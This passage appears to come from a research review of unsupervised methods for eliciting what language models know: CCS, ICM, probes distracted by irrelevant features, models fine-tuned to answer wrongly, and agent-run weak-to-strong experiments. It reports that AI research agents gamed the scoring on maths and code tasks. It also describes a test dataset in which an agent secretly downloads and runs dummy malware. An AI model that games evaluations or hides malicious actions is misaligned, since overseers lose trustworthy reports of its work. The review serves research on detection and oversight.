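Suppose the most popular answer is correct on 950 of 1,000 test questions. A method that always predicted popular opinion would be 95% accurate. A method that tracked the truth but made random errors on 6% of the questions would look slightly worse, at 94%. But researchers want unsupervised elicitation for questions like the 50 that most people get wrong, and on those the method based on popular opinion would score 0%, while the one that tracked the truth would still score about 94%.

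The identification problem is finding out which feature a method has picked up. To solve it, researchers need questions on which the candidate features lead to different answers.

### Any feature can satisfy the CCS loss

A team from Google DeepMind and Google Research proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy the CCS loss perfectly. Burns and colleagues had expected few features other than truth to have the consistency that the loss rewards.

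Their Theorem 1 starts with any function h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question q. It could be 1 when the correct answer is "Yes", but it could just as well be 1 when the question contains the letter k. The theorem states that the probe

p(x⁺) = h(q), p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q)

has the lowest possible loss and gives h(q) as its answer. Substituting these values into the two losses and the averaged answer gives:

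L_consistency = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

L_confidence = min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0

p̃ = ½ [h + (1 − (1 − h))] = h

The proof is short because the loss only compares the two texts of one question, so it doesn't connect the answer about cats and mammals to the answer about London and France.

Theorem 2 extends the result to probes with probabilities between 0 and 1. Take any trained probe and any set of answers g. Wherever the probe's answer differs from g, replace each of its two probabilities p with 1 − p. The new probe gives exactly the answers in g and has the same loss as the original.

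In the earlier example about cats, the probabilities 0.80 and 0.30 would become 0.20 and 0.70, which changes the answer from "Yes" to "No". The consistency loss is 0.01 both times. The theorem uses the symmetric version of the confidence loss:

L_confidence = min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)²

This is 0.04 before and after the change. With the original confidence loss, it would fall from 0.09 to 0.04, so the wrong answer would have the lower loss.

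The theorems show that such probes exist as mathematical functions, but not that training will find them or that a linear probe can represent them. The restriction to linear probes matters less on a small dataset, because a linear probe with more weights than there are training texts can usually fit almost any set of answers.

So the result depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a training process to reach some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. The bias can come from the model, the prompt or the training algorithm. It may well lead to the truth, and the accuracy of CCS on ordinary datasets suggests that it often leads to something close, but the logic of negation doesn't guarantee this.

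### Random words and Alice's opinion

The Google team then tested whether CCS, PCA and clustering pick up other features in practice. In most experiments they used Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and they trained each probe from 50 random starts.

In one experiment, researchers used the methods to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. Every unsupervised method fell to about 50% accuracy on sentiment. PCA and clustering sorted the reviews by the added word instead, as did many of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy. A probe trained on labels still worked well, so the information about sentiment was still present.

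Real datasets are unlikely to contain anything so strange, so the researchers also tried adding an opinion. In the prompt, they described Alice as an expert on film reviews with whom everyone agrees, stated her view of the review, and asked what the model thought. They chose Alice's view at random. The unsupervised methods predicted her view accurately and the actual sentiment poorly. The effect was weaker in an instruction-tuned T5 model, but a similar pattern appeared when the prompt repeated Alice's view several times.

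The probes missed the sentiment. They may have found the beliefs of a simulated person instead, but the researchers point out the simpler possibility that the probes only detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" after Alice's name matched the one at the end of the prompt. Only the first explanation would show that a probe can pick up someone else's beliefs instead of the model's own.

Another experiment avoided this ambiguity by never stating Alice's view of the test item. The prompt showed Alice sorting texts by topic and, because she disliked capitalism, answering wrongly whenever the text was about a company. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave the wrong answer on companies while doing well on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting weights. PCA and clustering mostly gave the right topic, and an instruction-tuned model was unaffected.

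The last experiment changed only the wording of the prompt. On TruthfulQA, telling Chinchilla to read each question literally and avoid common myths made the unsupervised methods more accurate, whether or not the prompt attributed the answers to a professor. The differences were less systematic on other models. The researchers argue that a method that detects knowledge shouldn't need this instruction. Even if the instruction helps by making truth more salient, as a defender could argue, researchers would need labels to discover which wording works best.

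In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) repeated these experiments on other models, including Mistral 7B. Random words reduced CCS to 53% accuracy there too. Alice's stated opinion was often a distraction, though less so than in the original experiments. The company experiment did not replicate on any of the three models they tried. The basic problem therefore seems real, but its size depends a lot on the model and the distraction.

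### Removing a distracting feature

It's odd that "Banana" can mislead a probe at all. The word appears in both texts of a contrast pair, so it shouldn't help to tell them apart. Laurito and colleagues explain this by supposing that models also represent combinations of features. Imagine an activation that is 1 when a text ends in "positive. Banana" or "negative. Shed", and −1 for the other two combinations:

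| End of the text | Activation | After subtracting the mean of all texts with the same label | After subtracting the mean of texts with the same label and word |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive. Banana | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| negative. Banana | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| positive. Shed | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| negative. Shed | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The usual subtraction doesn't change this activation, because its mean for each label is already zero. A probe that used it would give confident, opposite answers to the two texts of every pair, and would classify every "Banana" review as positive and every "Shed" review as negative. Subtracting a separate mean for each word removes the activation.

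In a real dataset, researchers won't know which features to separate. Laurito and colleagues therefore average the activations of the two texts in each pair and cluster the pairs by these averages. One text in each pair is true and the other false, so truth should cancel out of the average and the clusters should reflect other features. They then normalize the activations within each cluster and train the probe as usual.

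With Mistral 7B, accuracy changed as follows. The last column treats standard normalization as the floor and a labelled probe as the ceiling:

| Distraction | Method | Standard normalization | Cluster normalization | Labelled probe | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 59% |
| Random words | PCA | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 70% |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 72% |
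| Alice's opinion | PCA | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 6% |

Cluster normalization substantially improves CCS, but it made almost no difference when Laurito and colleagues changed only the wording of the prompt. CCS averaged 66% with a plain prompt and 76% with the professor prompt, compared with 65% and 76% after clustering. There was no distracting feature to remove. Laurito and colleagues also acknowledge that the method can't distinguish a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

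Canavan and colleagues later tried cluster normalization on maths problems in which a professor endorsed one of two solutions, and it didn't appreciably improve CCS or PCA. The reason isn't clear. The clusters may not have corresponded to the professor's view, or truth may have affected the pair averages, in which case normalizing by cluster could remove some of the signal the probe needed.

### Narrowing down the candidates

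Burns had anticipated part of the problem in 2022, writing that a language model trained on human text might represent both what is true and what a person would say, and that CCS could find either. Burns suggested that a model would consistently represent only a few such truth-like features. If researchers could list them all, they would need only a few more bits of information to pick the right one.

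Those bits might come from questions that only a superhuman model can answer. The feature for human opinion should give roughly even odds on such questions, since people don't know the answer, while the feature for the model's own belief should strongly favor one answer.

The Google team doubts that the list would be short, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text. They also expect that more consistency conditions won't exclude these features, because a simulated person's beliefs can satisfy the same conditions.

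The length of the list may matter less than either side suggests, because picking one feature out of 1,000 takes only about 10 bits. It matters more whether researchers can reliably get those bits without knowing the answers. The proposed test works when people are unsure, but people are often confident and wrong, and in those cases both features would indicate high confidence.

Wen and colleagues instead accept the criticism of methods based on logical consistency alone, and present mutual predictability as ICM's solution. Many features give a statement and its negation opposite labels, but ICM also requires the labels on thousands of different items to predict one another. This connects different questions, which the CCS loss does not do.

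That should rule out arbitrary features, such as a random set of labels. It's less clear that it rules out the most worrying ones, because common misconceptions can predict one another, and so can the opinions of a political group. In Qiu and colleagues' theory, a search for coherence also needs the correct answers to be more coherent than the alternatives.

TruthfulQA provides some evidence because its questions target common misconceptions. ICM could hardly have reached 90.9% accuracy on them by following popular opinion, even with help from a consistency rule based on gold labels. But the gold labels also match what a well-informed person would say, so we can't tell from this result whether ICM found what the model itself knows or what it predicts an expert would say.

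### A hidden preference for the sun

Wen and colleagues designed one test that they expected ICM to fail. They imagined someone who likes poems about the sun, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only one poem per pair contained the word "sun". That poem was always the correct choice, but the task description asked only which poem was better.

On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, ICM did no better than guessing. Nothing would lead the model to associate good poetry with the sun, so the labels could fit the model's usual criteria for a good poem without matching the hidden preference. Wen and colleagues conclude that ICM can't elicit a concept unless it is salient to the model.

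The result is useful as a check that ICM has no access to the gold labels. It is a fairly weak test of whether ICM finds the truth, because no method could have inferred this preference from the description and the poems alone. A harder test would use a concept that the description states clearly and the model understands, along with a more salient feature that leads to different answers.

### Models trained to answer wrongly

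*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) shows that labels don't remove the identification problem either. In its example, an AI system reads weather reports that give temperature, rainfall and wind speed. People ask it whether the sun was shining, which the reports don't record. An honest system would give its own best guess, while another system might predict what its evaluators would conclude. If the evaluators are right about every training question, both systems get full marks.

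Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce the honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. The theorem doesn't show that training will usually go wrong, and it doesn't apply to methods that use a model's activations.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested whether probes can find the truth when a model's output is wrong. They fine-tuned eight base models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 models. The models learned to answer correctly when a prompt included the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it included Bob. On addition problems, for example, Bob accepts only sums whose first digit is one too high, so he would call 22 + 59 = 91 true and 22 + 59 = 81 false.

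In the main experiment, the researchers trained probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. In the training data, the correct answer and the model's output were nearly always the same, so a probe could have learned either. The two differed on the test questions, so the researchers could tell which one a probe had learned.

Mallen and colleagues calculated PGR from AUROCs, with their own floor and ceiling. The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers from the model's last layer, and the ceiling is that of a probe trained on the correct answers in Alice's prompts. Averaged over the datasets, the floor was 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. A PGR of 0 means the probe tracks the truth no better than Bob's answers do, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would if the model were answering honestly. These scores aren't comparable with OpenAI's because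 the floor is different.

These were the results on Bob's hardest questions:

| Probe | PGR when trained on Alice's easy questions | PGR when trained on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on labelled contrast pairs | 0.75 | Not applicable |
| CCS | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.36 |

A PGR of 0.75 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.79, which is encouraging for a probe trained without Bob's questions or any hard ones. The unsupervised probes also did much better than Bob's answers would have. But the last column shows that they did considerably worse when Bob's questions and the hard ones were included in training. This is a weakness because the ability to train on any question is supposed to be an advantage of methods without labels. Perhaps the two names became a distraction, as "Banana" and "Shed" had.

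CCS and PCA did differ from labelled probes in one useful way: they rarely followed Bob's answers, while labelled probes sometimes did, especially in the later layers of a network. Mallen and colleagues suggest that a labelled probe that also tended to ignore context could combine the strengths of both kinds of probe.

The average also hides some unstable results. On questions about who wrote a book, the floor and the ceiling were both 0.64, and CCS got a PGR of −14.59. The researchers averaged the AUROCs before calculating the overall PGR, which kept this dataset from dominating it.

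CCS was sensitive to wording here too. On Mistral 7B, its PGR fell from 0.67 to −0.01 when the questions came in a mixture of formats. Ending every prompt with the same question about factual correctness raised it to 0.52.

These models are an artificial case, since the researchers trained them on the correct answers as well as the wrong ones. That may have made the truth easier to find than it would be in a model whose training only ever favored the wrong answer.

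### When another feature is more salient than truth

Canavan and colleagues looked for failures in more realistic data. They compared prompting methods, CCS, PCA and a form of easy-to-hard generalization, in which a probe learns from labelled claims about which of two numbers is larger. They didn't run ICM itself, but they included bootstrapped few-shot prompting, which takes less compute.

Canavan and colleagues took pairs of solutions to GSM8K problems, one right and one wrong, and added an irrelevant feature to one solution in each pair, chosen at random. When the prompt mentioned that a professor agreed with one of the answers, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Unusual punctuation changed most scores by less than 5 points, and writing a solution in the past or future tense changed most by less than 2. They suspect that the professor's view is more salient to the model.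 So an irrelevant feature doesn't always ruin a method's accuracy, but researchers may not know in advance which features will.

Two other datasets already contained competing features. One consists of political statements from a fact-checking website, labelled for accuracy and for political leaning, with no correlation between the two. Every method followed political leaning when the prompt was about political leaning. When the prompt was about factual accuracy, nearly every method still followed political leaning more closely than accuracy. The other dataset consists of comments from a news site. When the prompt was about whether a comment was sexually explicit, most methods tracked toxicity about as closely as sexual explicitness, or more closely.

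This is stronger evidence than the "Banana" experiment, because a real user could easily run into this problem. For example, a method for checking political claims might sort them by party rather than by truth. Because the desired concept was explicit in the prompts, a hidden goal like the preference for the sun can't explain the failures.

The exceptions were ensembles of PCA probes, which followed accuracy on the political statements, and bootstrapped prompting, which followed explicitness on the news comments. Neither method avoided the distraction on both datasets.

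### Training data with few bad examples

Canavan and colleagues simulated a search for malicious code in mostly harmless data. An AI agent wrote sequences of ten shell commands, either while trying to do a task faithfully or while secretly downloading and running a dummy malware file. The training sets were 50%, 99% or 100% safe, and the methods had to rank safe sequences above malicious ones.

When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe had an AUROC above 0.75. It reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The probe learned only from labelled number comparisons, so the balance of the shell commands didn't affect it.

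A probe trained on which number is larger detects malicious commands surprisingly well. But with an 8-billion-parameter model, the same probe reached only 0.67, while CCS and some other methods could reach 0.75 on balanced data. Even 0.87 would leave a lot of work for a human reviewer. If one sequence in a hundred were malicious, on average about 13 of the 99 safe ones would look more suspicious than the malicious one.

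The unsupervised methods were already weak on balanced data, partly because text length influenced their predictions. Unbalanced data often made them worse, but on the maths problems PCA, like CCS, did surprisingly well when every training solution was incorrect.

The shell data also has a shortcut. A weaker model wrote at least one step in 58% of the safe sequences, but it wrote none of the steps in the malicious ones. A detector that perfectly recognised the weaker model's writing, and guessed otherwise, would have an AUROC of

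0.58 × 1 + 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.79

A probe that used this shortcut would beat most of the methods without recognising any malicious command. There is no evidence that the successful probe did so, but the dataset can't rule that out.

### Questions without a right answer

Some questions are too hard for a model, and some have no objective answer. A good method should be confident about a maths solution and unsure about whether a political opinion is correct. Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with liberal and conservative opinions and measured this with a score they call relative confidence:

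relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / [½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (μ_G − μ_P)²]

G stands for the truth scores of the maths solutions and P for those of the political opinions, and μ_G and μ_P are their means. Three sets of invented scores show how it works. In each, half the maths solutions score 3 and half score −3:

| Scores for the political opinions | Relative confidence | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
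| Half 0.5, half −0.5 | 0.97 | Unsure about politics, as it should be |
| Half 3, half −3 | 0.50 | As confident about politics as about maths |
| All 4 | 0.53 | Treats every political opinion as true |

Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method scored below 60%, even though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths problems. According to the researchers' summary, some methods learned to distinguish maths from politics instead of true from false, and bootstrapped prompting treated politics as a factual subject and marked all the liberal answers correct.

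This is a serious problem for bootstrapping, because each round can turn a slight leaning into a firm rule. A user who saw only the method's high accuracy on maths would have no reason to expect this problem. However, mixing school maths with politics is artificial, and the sharp contrast may have led some methods to separate the two.

### Combining several probes or a few labels

If the most salient feature isn't the truth, one of the next most salient might be. Canavan and colleagues therefore built ensembles, which add up the scores of 128 or 256 random probes or PCA directions. They tried two ways of choosing the weights:

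- **Consensus.** Each probe labels the training set. It gets a weight of 1 if it agrees with the current ensemble on more than half the examples and −1 if it doesn't, so that the probes don't cancel each other out.
- **Easy labels.** Probes that do better on the labelled number comparisons get more weight.

They also trained single probes on a weighted sum of the CCS loss and an ordinary loss on the easy labels. They hoped that unsupervised training would find concepts that matter in the hard data, and that the easy labels would exclude the irrelevant ones.

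These methods occasionally succeeded, as the PCA ensembles did on the political statements, but they weren't reliable across the datasets. That isn't surprising for the consensus method, since a feature that dominates most of the probes will also dominate their vote. Rescaling the probes to have equal influence made results worse on the maths problems that included a professor's opinion.

Easy labels have a different problem. A set of number comparisons contains no professors' opinions or politically slanted statements, so a probe can't learn from it to ignore those features. Correctly labeled easy examples that include the distraction might work better, but researchers would first have to know what the distraction was.

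Canavan and colleagues didn't test any method that uses fine-tuning, including weak-to-strong training methods. ICM's results on GSM8K and TruthfulQA came from fine-tuning, so ICM might do better on the datasets they used than the less compute-intensive prompting method did. They also didn't test models that deliberately interfere with elicitation, or remedies such as using a rough classifier to rebalance the training data.

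## Comparing methods across papers, and what a shared score did to the research

Canavan and colleagues ran probes and prompts on the same difficult datasets, so readers can compare those methods directly. Results from different papers are harder to compare. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy in 2022 and ICM reached 90.9% on TruthfulQA in 2025, but the two experiments used different models, questions and training methods.

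The comparison now also includes methods that AI agents invented. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, described a team of agents that searched for ways to raise PGR. The table compares the design of that study with the main earlier ones:

| Study | Model | Tasks | Floor | Ceiling | Gold labels used for the ceiling | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
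| Burns and colleagues, 2022 (CCS) | Six models, including T5 and GPT-J | Ten datasets with two possible answers | Calibrated zero-shot prompt | Labelled probe | Up to 600 per dataset | Accuracy |
| Burns and colleagues, 2023 (weak labels) | Base models from the GPT-4 family | 22 language datasets, chess, reward modelling | Weak supervisor | Fine-tuned model | Training set for each task | Accuracy, PGR |
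| Wen and colleagues, 2025 (ICM) | Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | GSM8K, TruthfulQA, Alpaca | Zero-shot prompt | Fine-tuned model | 2,048 to 2,560 per dataset | Accuracy |
| Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026 (simple methods) | Same as ICM | Same as ICM | Zero-shot prompt | Prompted or fine-tuned model | About 2,000 or 30,000 | Accuracy, share of gap |
| Canavan and colleagues, 2026 (stress tests) | Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | Altered GSM8K, political claims, shell commands and others | Zero-shot prompt, random labels, random probe | Labelled prompt or probe | Training set for each task | Accuracy, AUROC |
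| *Coherence Maximization*, 2026 | Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and OLMo 3 | Survey opinions, preferences, political answers | Zero-shot prompt to a chat model | Labelled prompt | As many as ICM labels | Accuracy, a judge's score out of 5 |
| Wen and colleagues, 2026 (AI agents) | Qwen3-4B-Base | Chat preferences, maths, code | Weak supervisor | Fine-tuned model | Training set for each task | PGR |

### Which results are comparable

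The closest comparison across papers is between ICM and the simple methods, because Shrivastava and colleagues used the same base models and datasets with similar settings, though with better prompts. The other safe comparisons are within a single study.

The PGR scores in the two studies that report them aren't comparable. Burns and colleagues recovered nearly 80% of the gap on language tasks in 2023, a median over 22 datasets. The best method in the 2026 study recovered 97% on a single task, chat preferences, with a different student and supervisor. Some of the 2026 test data also came from sources the student had not trained on.

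Even "zero-shot" has several meanings in these papers. In 2022, it meant a calibrated prompt. For ICM, Wen and colleagues used a prompt that Anthropic had developed to make base models behave like assistants. In *Coherence Maximization*, the zero-shot baseline is a chat model told which group of people to represent. The gains over zero-shot in these papers are therefore measured against different baselines.

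PGR also depends on the measure used to calculate it, and EleutherAI used AUROC instead of accuracy. If a supervisor, student and ceiling have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, the PGR is 0.50. The same three models could have AUROCs of 0.66, 0.80 and 0.86, which would give a PGR of 0.70.

Researchers can also compare methods by what they optimise. Qiu and colleagues show that simple bootstrapping approximately maximises coherence. They also show that debate, in which copies of a model argue for opposing claims, is a special case of their own procedure. If so, these methods are more similar than they appear, which fits the finding that bootstrapping did nearly as well as ICM.

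### ICM's rerun of CCS

Wen and colleagues ran CCS on the same three test sets as ICM. They also fine-tuned models on labels from GPT-4o. Accuracy was as follows, in per cent:

| Test set | CCS | GPT-4o labels | ICM | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.0 | 75.1 | 77.0 | 78.1 (gold) |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 | 92.0 (gold) |
| Alpaca | 53.0 | 65.2 | 68.0 | 65.5 (human) |

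ICM leads CCS by 10.0, 27.9 and 15.0 points. This is much better evidence than a comparison with the 2022 average, since both methods were tested on the same questions. But ICM's labels were used to fine-tune a model, while CCS trained only a linear probe on a frozen network. For GSM8K, fine-tuning adjusted all 8 billion of the model's parameters.

That difference alone could have a large effect on accuracy. In the 2023 experiments, fine-tuning on gold labels was 10 points more accurate than training a linear probe on them, averaged over some of the language tasks. Those experiments used other models and datasets, but the 10-point gap is as large as ICM's whole lead on GSM8K.

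Researchers could separate the labels from the training method by filling in the missing cells of this table for GSM8K:

| Source of the labels | Linear probe | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 67.0 | Not reported |
| ICM | Not reported | 77.0 |
| Gold | Not reported | 78.1 |

Someone could fine-tune the model on CCS's answers, or train a probe on ICM's labels. Shrivastava and colleagues came close to the second experiment. Their probe, inspired by mutual predictability, did about as well as CCS on a few datasets. That suggests ICM's advantage depends partly on fine-tuning, although their probe was not ICM.

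Other choices also affected the comparison, some favoring CCS and others favoring ICM. Wen and colleagues used the test labels to choose the best layer for CCS and the better of its two readings, which raised its score. They also trained it with the settings from 2022, which may not suit Llama models. On TruthfulQA, a consistency rule that used gold labels helped ICM.

A 10-point lead on GSM8K could therefore come mostly from fine-tuning. The 27.9-point lead on TruthfulQA is probably too large to come mostly from fine-tuning, even allowing for the consistency rule. The results support using ICM with fine-tuning over CCS with a probe, but they don't show how much better ICM's labels are.

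The comparison with GPT-4o is cleaner because only the source of the labels changed. ICM led by 1.9 points on GSM8K, 9.0 on TruthfulQA and 2.8 on Alpaca. Wen and colleagues also report that ICM beat zero-shot prompts to commercial chat models by a large margin, but that comparison is again confounded, because the ICM model had trained on thousands of items from the task and the chat models had only a prompt.

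On GSM8K, CCS closes 0.63 of the gap between zero-shot prompting and fine-tuning on gold labels. That is much higher than its 0.24 in 2022, mainly because the zero-shot score on GSM8K was so low.

### Putting weak labels and no labels on one scale

In the 2026 study, Wen and colleagues tested several kinds of method with the same student, supervisor and test data. The supervisor was a Qwen chat model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen base model with 4 billion. Each task was to choose between two answers, such as deciding which of two chat responses is better.

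Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers:

- training on all the weak labels
- training on only the confident weak labels
- unsupervised elicitation, starting from the student's zero-shot answers
- training the student to write critiques that help the supervisor judge

They also tested zero-shot prompting, with a highly optimised prompt that Anthropic had used for its own base models. The best PGR on chat preferences was 0.23. This comparison puts supervised and unsupervised methods on one scale, which few earlier studies had done. But the unsupervised baseline was neither CCS nor ICM, so the result doesn't show how those methods compare with weak labels.

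The researchers then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent could propose ideas, write code, train models and read the others' findings. It could also submit predictions to a server and get back a PGR. After five more days, the best method had a PGR of 0.97. The agents had worked a total of 800 hours, which cost about $18,000.

This is a large improvement, but the agents had more time. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days would have put in 112 hours. The agents could also submit as many times as they liked, so they were choosing methods by their test scores. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test set more like a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods. The score of 0.97 is therefore probably somewhat higher than the method would get on new chat data.

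The agents also gamed the scoring, especially on maths and code, and the researchers disqualified the entries they caught.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, explains that the team chose this problem because it has a single objective measure of success. Most alignment problems don't have one. The experiment is therefore a good test of what happens when researchers optimise one score, but a poor guide to how agents would do on problems where success is harder to measure.

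### Combining CCS with weak labels

One of the agents' methods combined CCS with weak supervision and reached a PGR of 0.93. It works as follows:

1. Write each pair of responses in both orders and train a CCS probe on every layer of the student. Keep the layer with the lowest loss, which requires no labels.
2. Choose the reading of the probe that agrees with the weak labels on most items.
3. Give each training item a weight. If the probe and the weak label agree, the weight is the higher of their two confidences. If they disagree, it is a small fraction of the lower one.
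4. Fine-tune the student on the weak labels, drawing items with high weights more often.
5. Make small random changes to the fine-tuned parameters, and move in the directions that make the student's answers more confident and consistent.
6. Repeat with 16 random starts and combine the predictions, leaving out the most extreme ones.

The second step uses the weak labels to decide which side of the probe means "true". Burns and colleagues needed gold labels for this in 2022. A supervisor that is right only 60% of the time would usually be good enough, because the choice depends on a majority over the whole training set.

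The third step uses the probe to filter the supervisor's mistakes. Suppose the probe's confidence is 0.9 and the supervisor's is 0.7. If they agree, the item's weight is 0.9. If they disagree and the small fraction is 0.1, its weight is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, so the student trains on it about 13 times less often.

The fifth step applies the idea behind CCS to the student's answers. Let p(A>B) be the probability the student gives to A being better, and p(B>A) the probability it gives to B being better when the order is reversed. The method tries to increase the average of

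[1 − |p(A>B) − (1 − p(B>A))|] · |2p(A>B) − 1|

The first factor measures consistency and the second measures confidence. Some invented answers show what it rewards:

| Student's behaviour | p(A>B) | p(B>A) | Consistency | Confidence | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly sure that A is better | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always favours the first response | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
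| Always favours the longer response, which is A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last row scores highest, although length isn't the same as quality. The Google team proved that the CCS loss has the same weakness. Training on weak labels first should steer the student away from such shortcuts, but only if the supervisor doesn't use them too.

The method shows why a shared scale can be useful. CCS looks for structure in the student's activations, and weak labels carry some information about the task. Once both had a score on the same problem, an agent could combine them and see whether that helped. However, 0.93 is the score of the whole procedure, so we can't tell from it how much CCS contributed.

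### Transfer to maths, code and Claude

The researchers next tried two of the agents' methods on the maths and coding tasks. They allowed new settings but no changes to the methods. Anthropic gives the following PGRs:

| Method | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Best on chat preferences | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second method | 0.75 | Below 0 |

The best method learned something that wasn't specific to chat preferences, and its score on code was still double the human baseline. The second method relied heavily on the student's zero-shot answers, which were much worse on code than on maths. Its failure shows that a high PGR on one task can depend on the student already being good at that task.

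A larger test used Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic's production training system and another set of chat preferences. The gain was 0.5 points, which was within the noise. According to the technical report, the method tested had a PGR of 0.78 and was not the agents' best, although Anthropic's summary calls it their most effective and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* calls it the winning method. The researchers tried only one method, so the best one might have done better or worse.

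The method they tried estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong, then combines that with the student's own opinion. Suppose the supervisor prefers response B and is right 60% of the time, while the student gives A an 80% chance of being better. By Bayes' rule, the probability that A is better is

(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.73

The method therefore changes the label from B to A. If the student instead gives A a 50% chance, the result is 0.40 and the label stays B.

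Something like the second case seems to have happened with Claude. Wen and colleagues report that the base model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. They asked it only to choose A or B in a single word, and they suspect a better way of asking would have helped. That is plausible but untested. For now, the production result gives no evidence that the method is useful at that scale.

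### How agents converged on a few ideas

Wen and colleagues ran the experiment with two teams of nine agents. On one team, each agent started with a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. The other team's agents had no assigned directions.

To measure the variety of their ideas, Claude sorted each one into one of 11 categories. The researchers then calculated the entropy of the categories in use at each point:

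H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

where pₖ is the share of agents working on category k. Nine agents in nine different categories would have an entropy of 3.2 bits. If six of them moved to the same category and the other three stayed apart, it would fall to 1.4 bits.

The agents without assigned directions soon concentrated on a few categories, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions, while the agents with assigned directions kept exploring a wider range. The team without assigned directions made much less progress, though it still reached almost three times the human baseline.

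Both teams were trying to raise the same PGR, so sharing a score doesn't by itself lead researchers to the same ideas. Starting points mattered too. But each condition had only one team, and copies of one model probably produce more similar ideas than people at different institutions do.

The complexity of the agents' methods rose with PGR at first, then stayed nearly the same while PGR continued to rise. This is mildly reassuring, because a long list of small tricks would be more likely to work on only one dataset.

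### Scoring several benchmarks at once

A follow-up in August 2026 changed the score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents train small models to avoid ten kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For each benchmark, they measured

share closed = (score − untrained model's score) / (1 − untrained model's score)

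The ceiling is a perfect score instead of the score of a model trained on gold labels, so researchers don't need to train a ceiling model. But the shares aren't comparable with PGR or with the earlier results for ICM. For example, ICM's 77.0% on GSM8K is 0.96 of the way from zero-shot accuracy to the gold-label score, but 0.56 of the way to a perfect score.

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on three to five benchmarks. If a method closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average would be 63% and the geometric mean 43%. A method that made no progress on one benchmark would score zero overall. This makes it harder to get a high score by doing very well on a single benchmark.

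The best method for each failure closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap. For all ten failures, that method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never used. The comparison with humans was again uneven, because the 28 researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a score, while the agents tried dozens or hundreds of methods for each failure.

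A later version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), describes teams that optimised for just one benchmark. One team worked on prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the data it reads. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark it was developed on, but widened the gap by 11.9% on a second benchmark and closed 2.0% of it on a third.

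A larger experiment on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model to comply with harmful requests) had a similar result. Each of three eight-agent teams optimised for a different benchmark. They trained and scored 453 methods, and 405 passed checks for lost ability and excessive refusals, but almost none of the gains carried over.

These experiments are the most direct evidence that optimising a single score can produce a method that works only on that score's benchmark. This doesn't always happen, as the best method from April did transfer from chat preferences to maths. The follow-up also found that the amount of transfer depends on the benchmark. This is hard to predict, so scoring methods on several benchmarks is safer.

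Researchers can test on more benchmarks only where benchmarks exist. In another account of the work, Chen and colleagues contrast failures that have public benchmarks with harder tasks, such as eliciting a model's latent knowledge. Anthropic adds that the agents' methods may have damaged abilities that the researchers didn't measure.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes a broader version of this argument. Researchers can't measure alignment directly, so they use substitutes such as tests of honesty. If they misjudge what a substitute measures, every result based on it can be wrong in the same way without anyone noticing.

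### Whether the score narrowed the research

There seems to be no study of how researchers in this area chose their methods and tasks, or of what they tried and abandoned. The evidence about people comes from the design of their papers, which usually leave out failed attempts, so researchers might have tried a wider range of experiments than they published. The agents' logs are more complete, but they record Claude's choices rather than people's.

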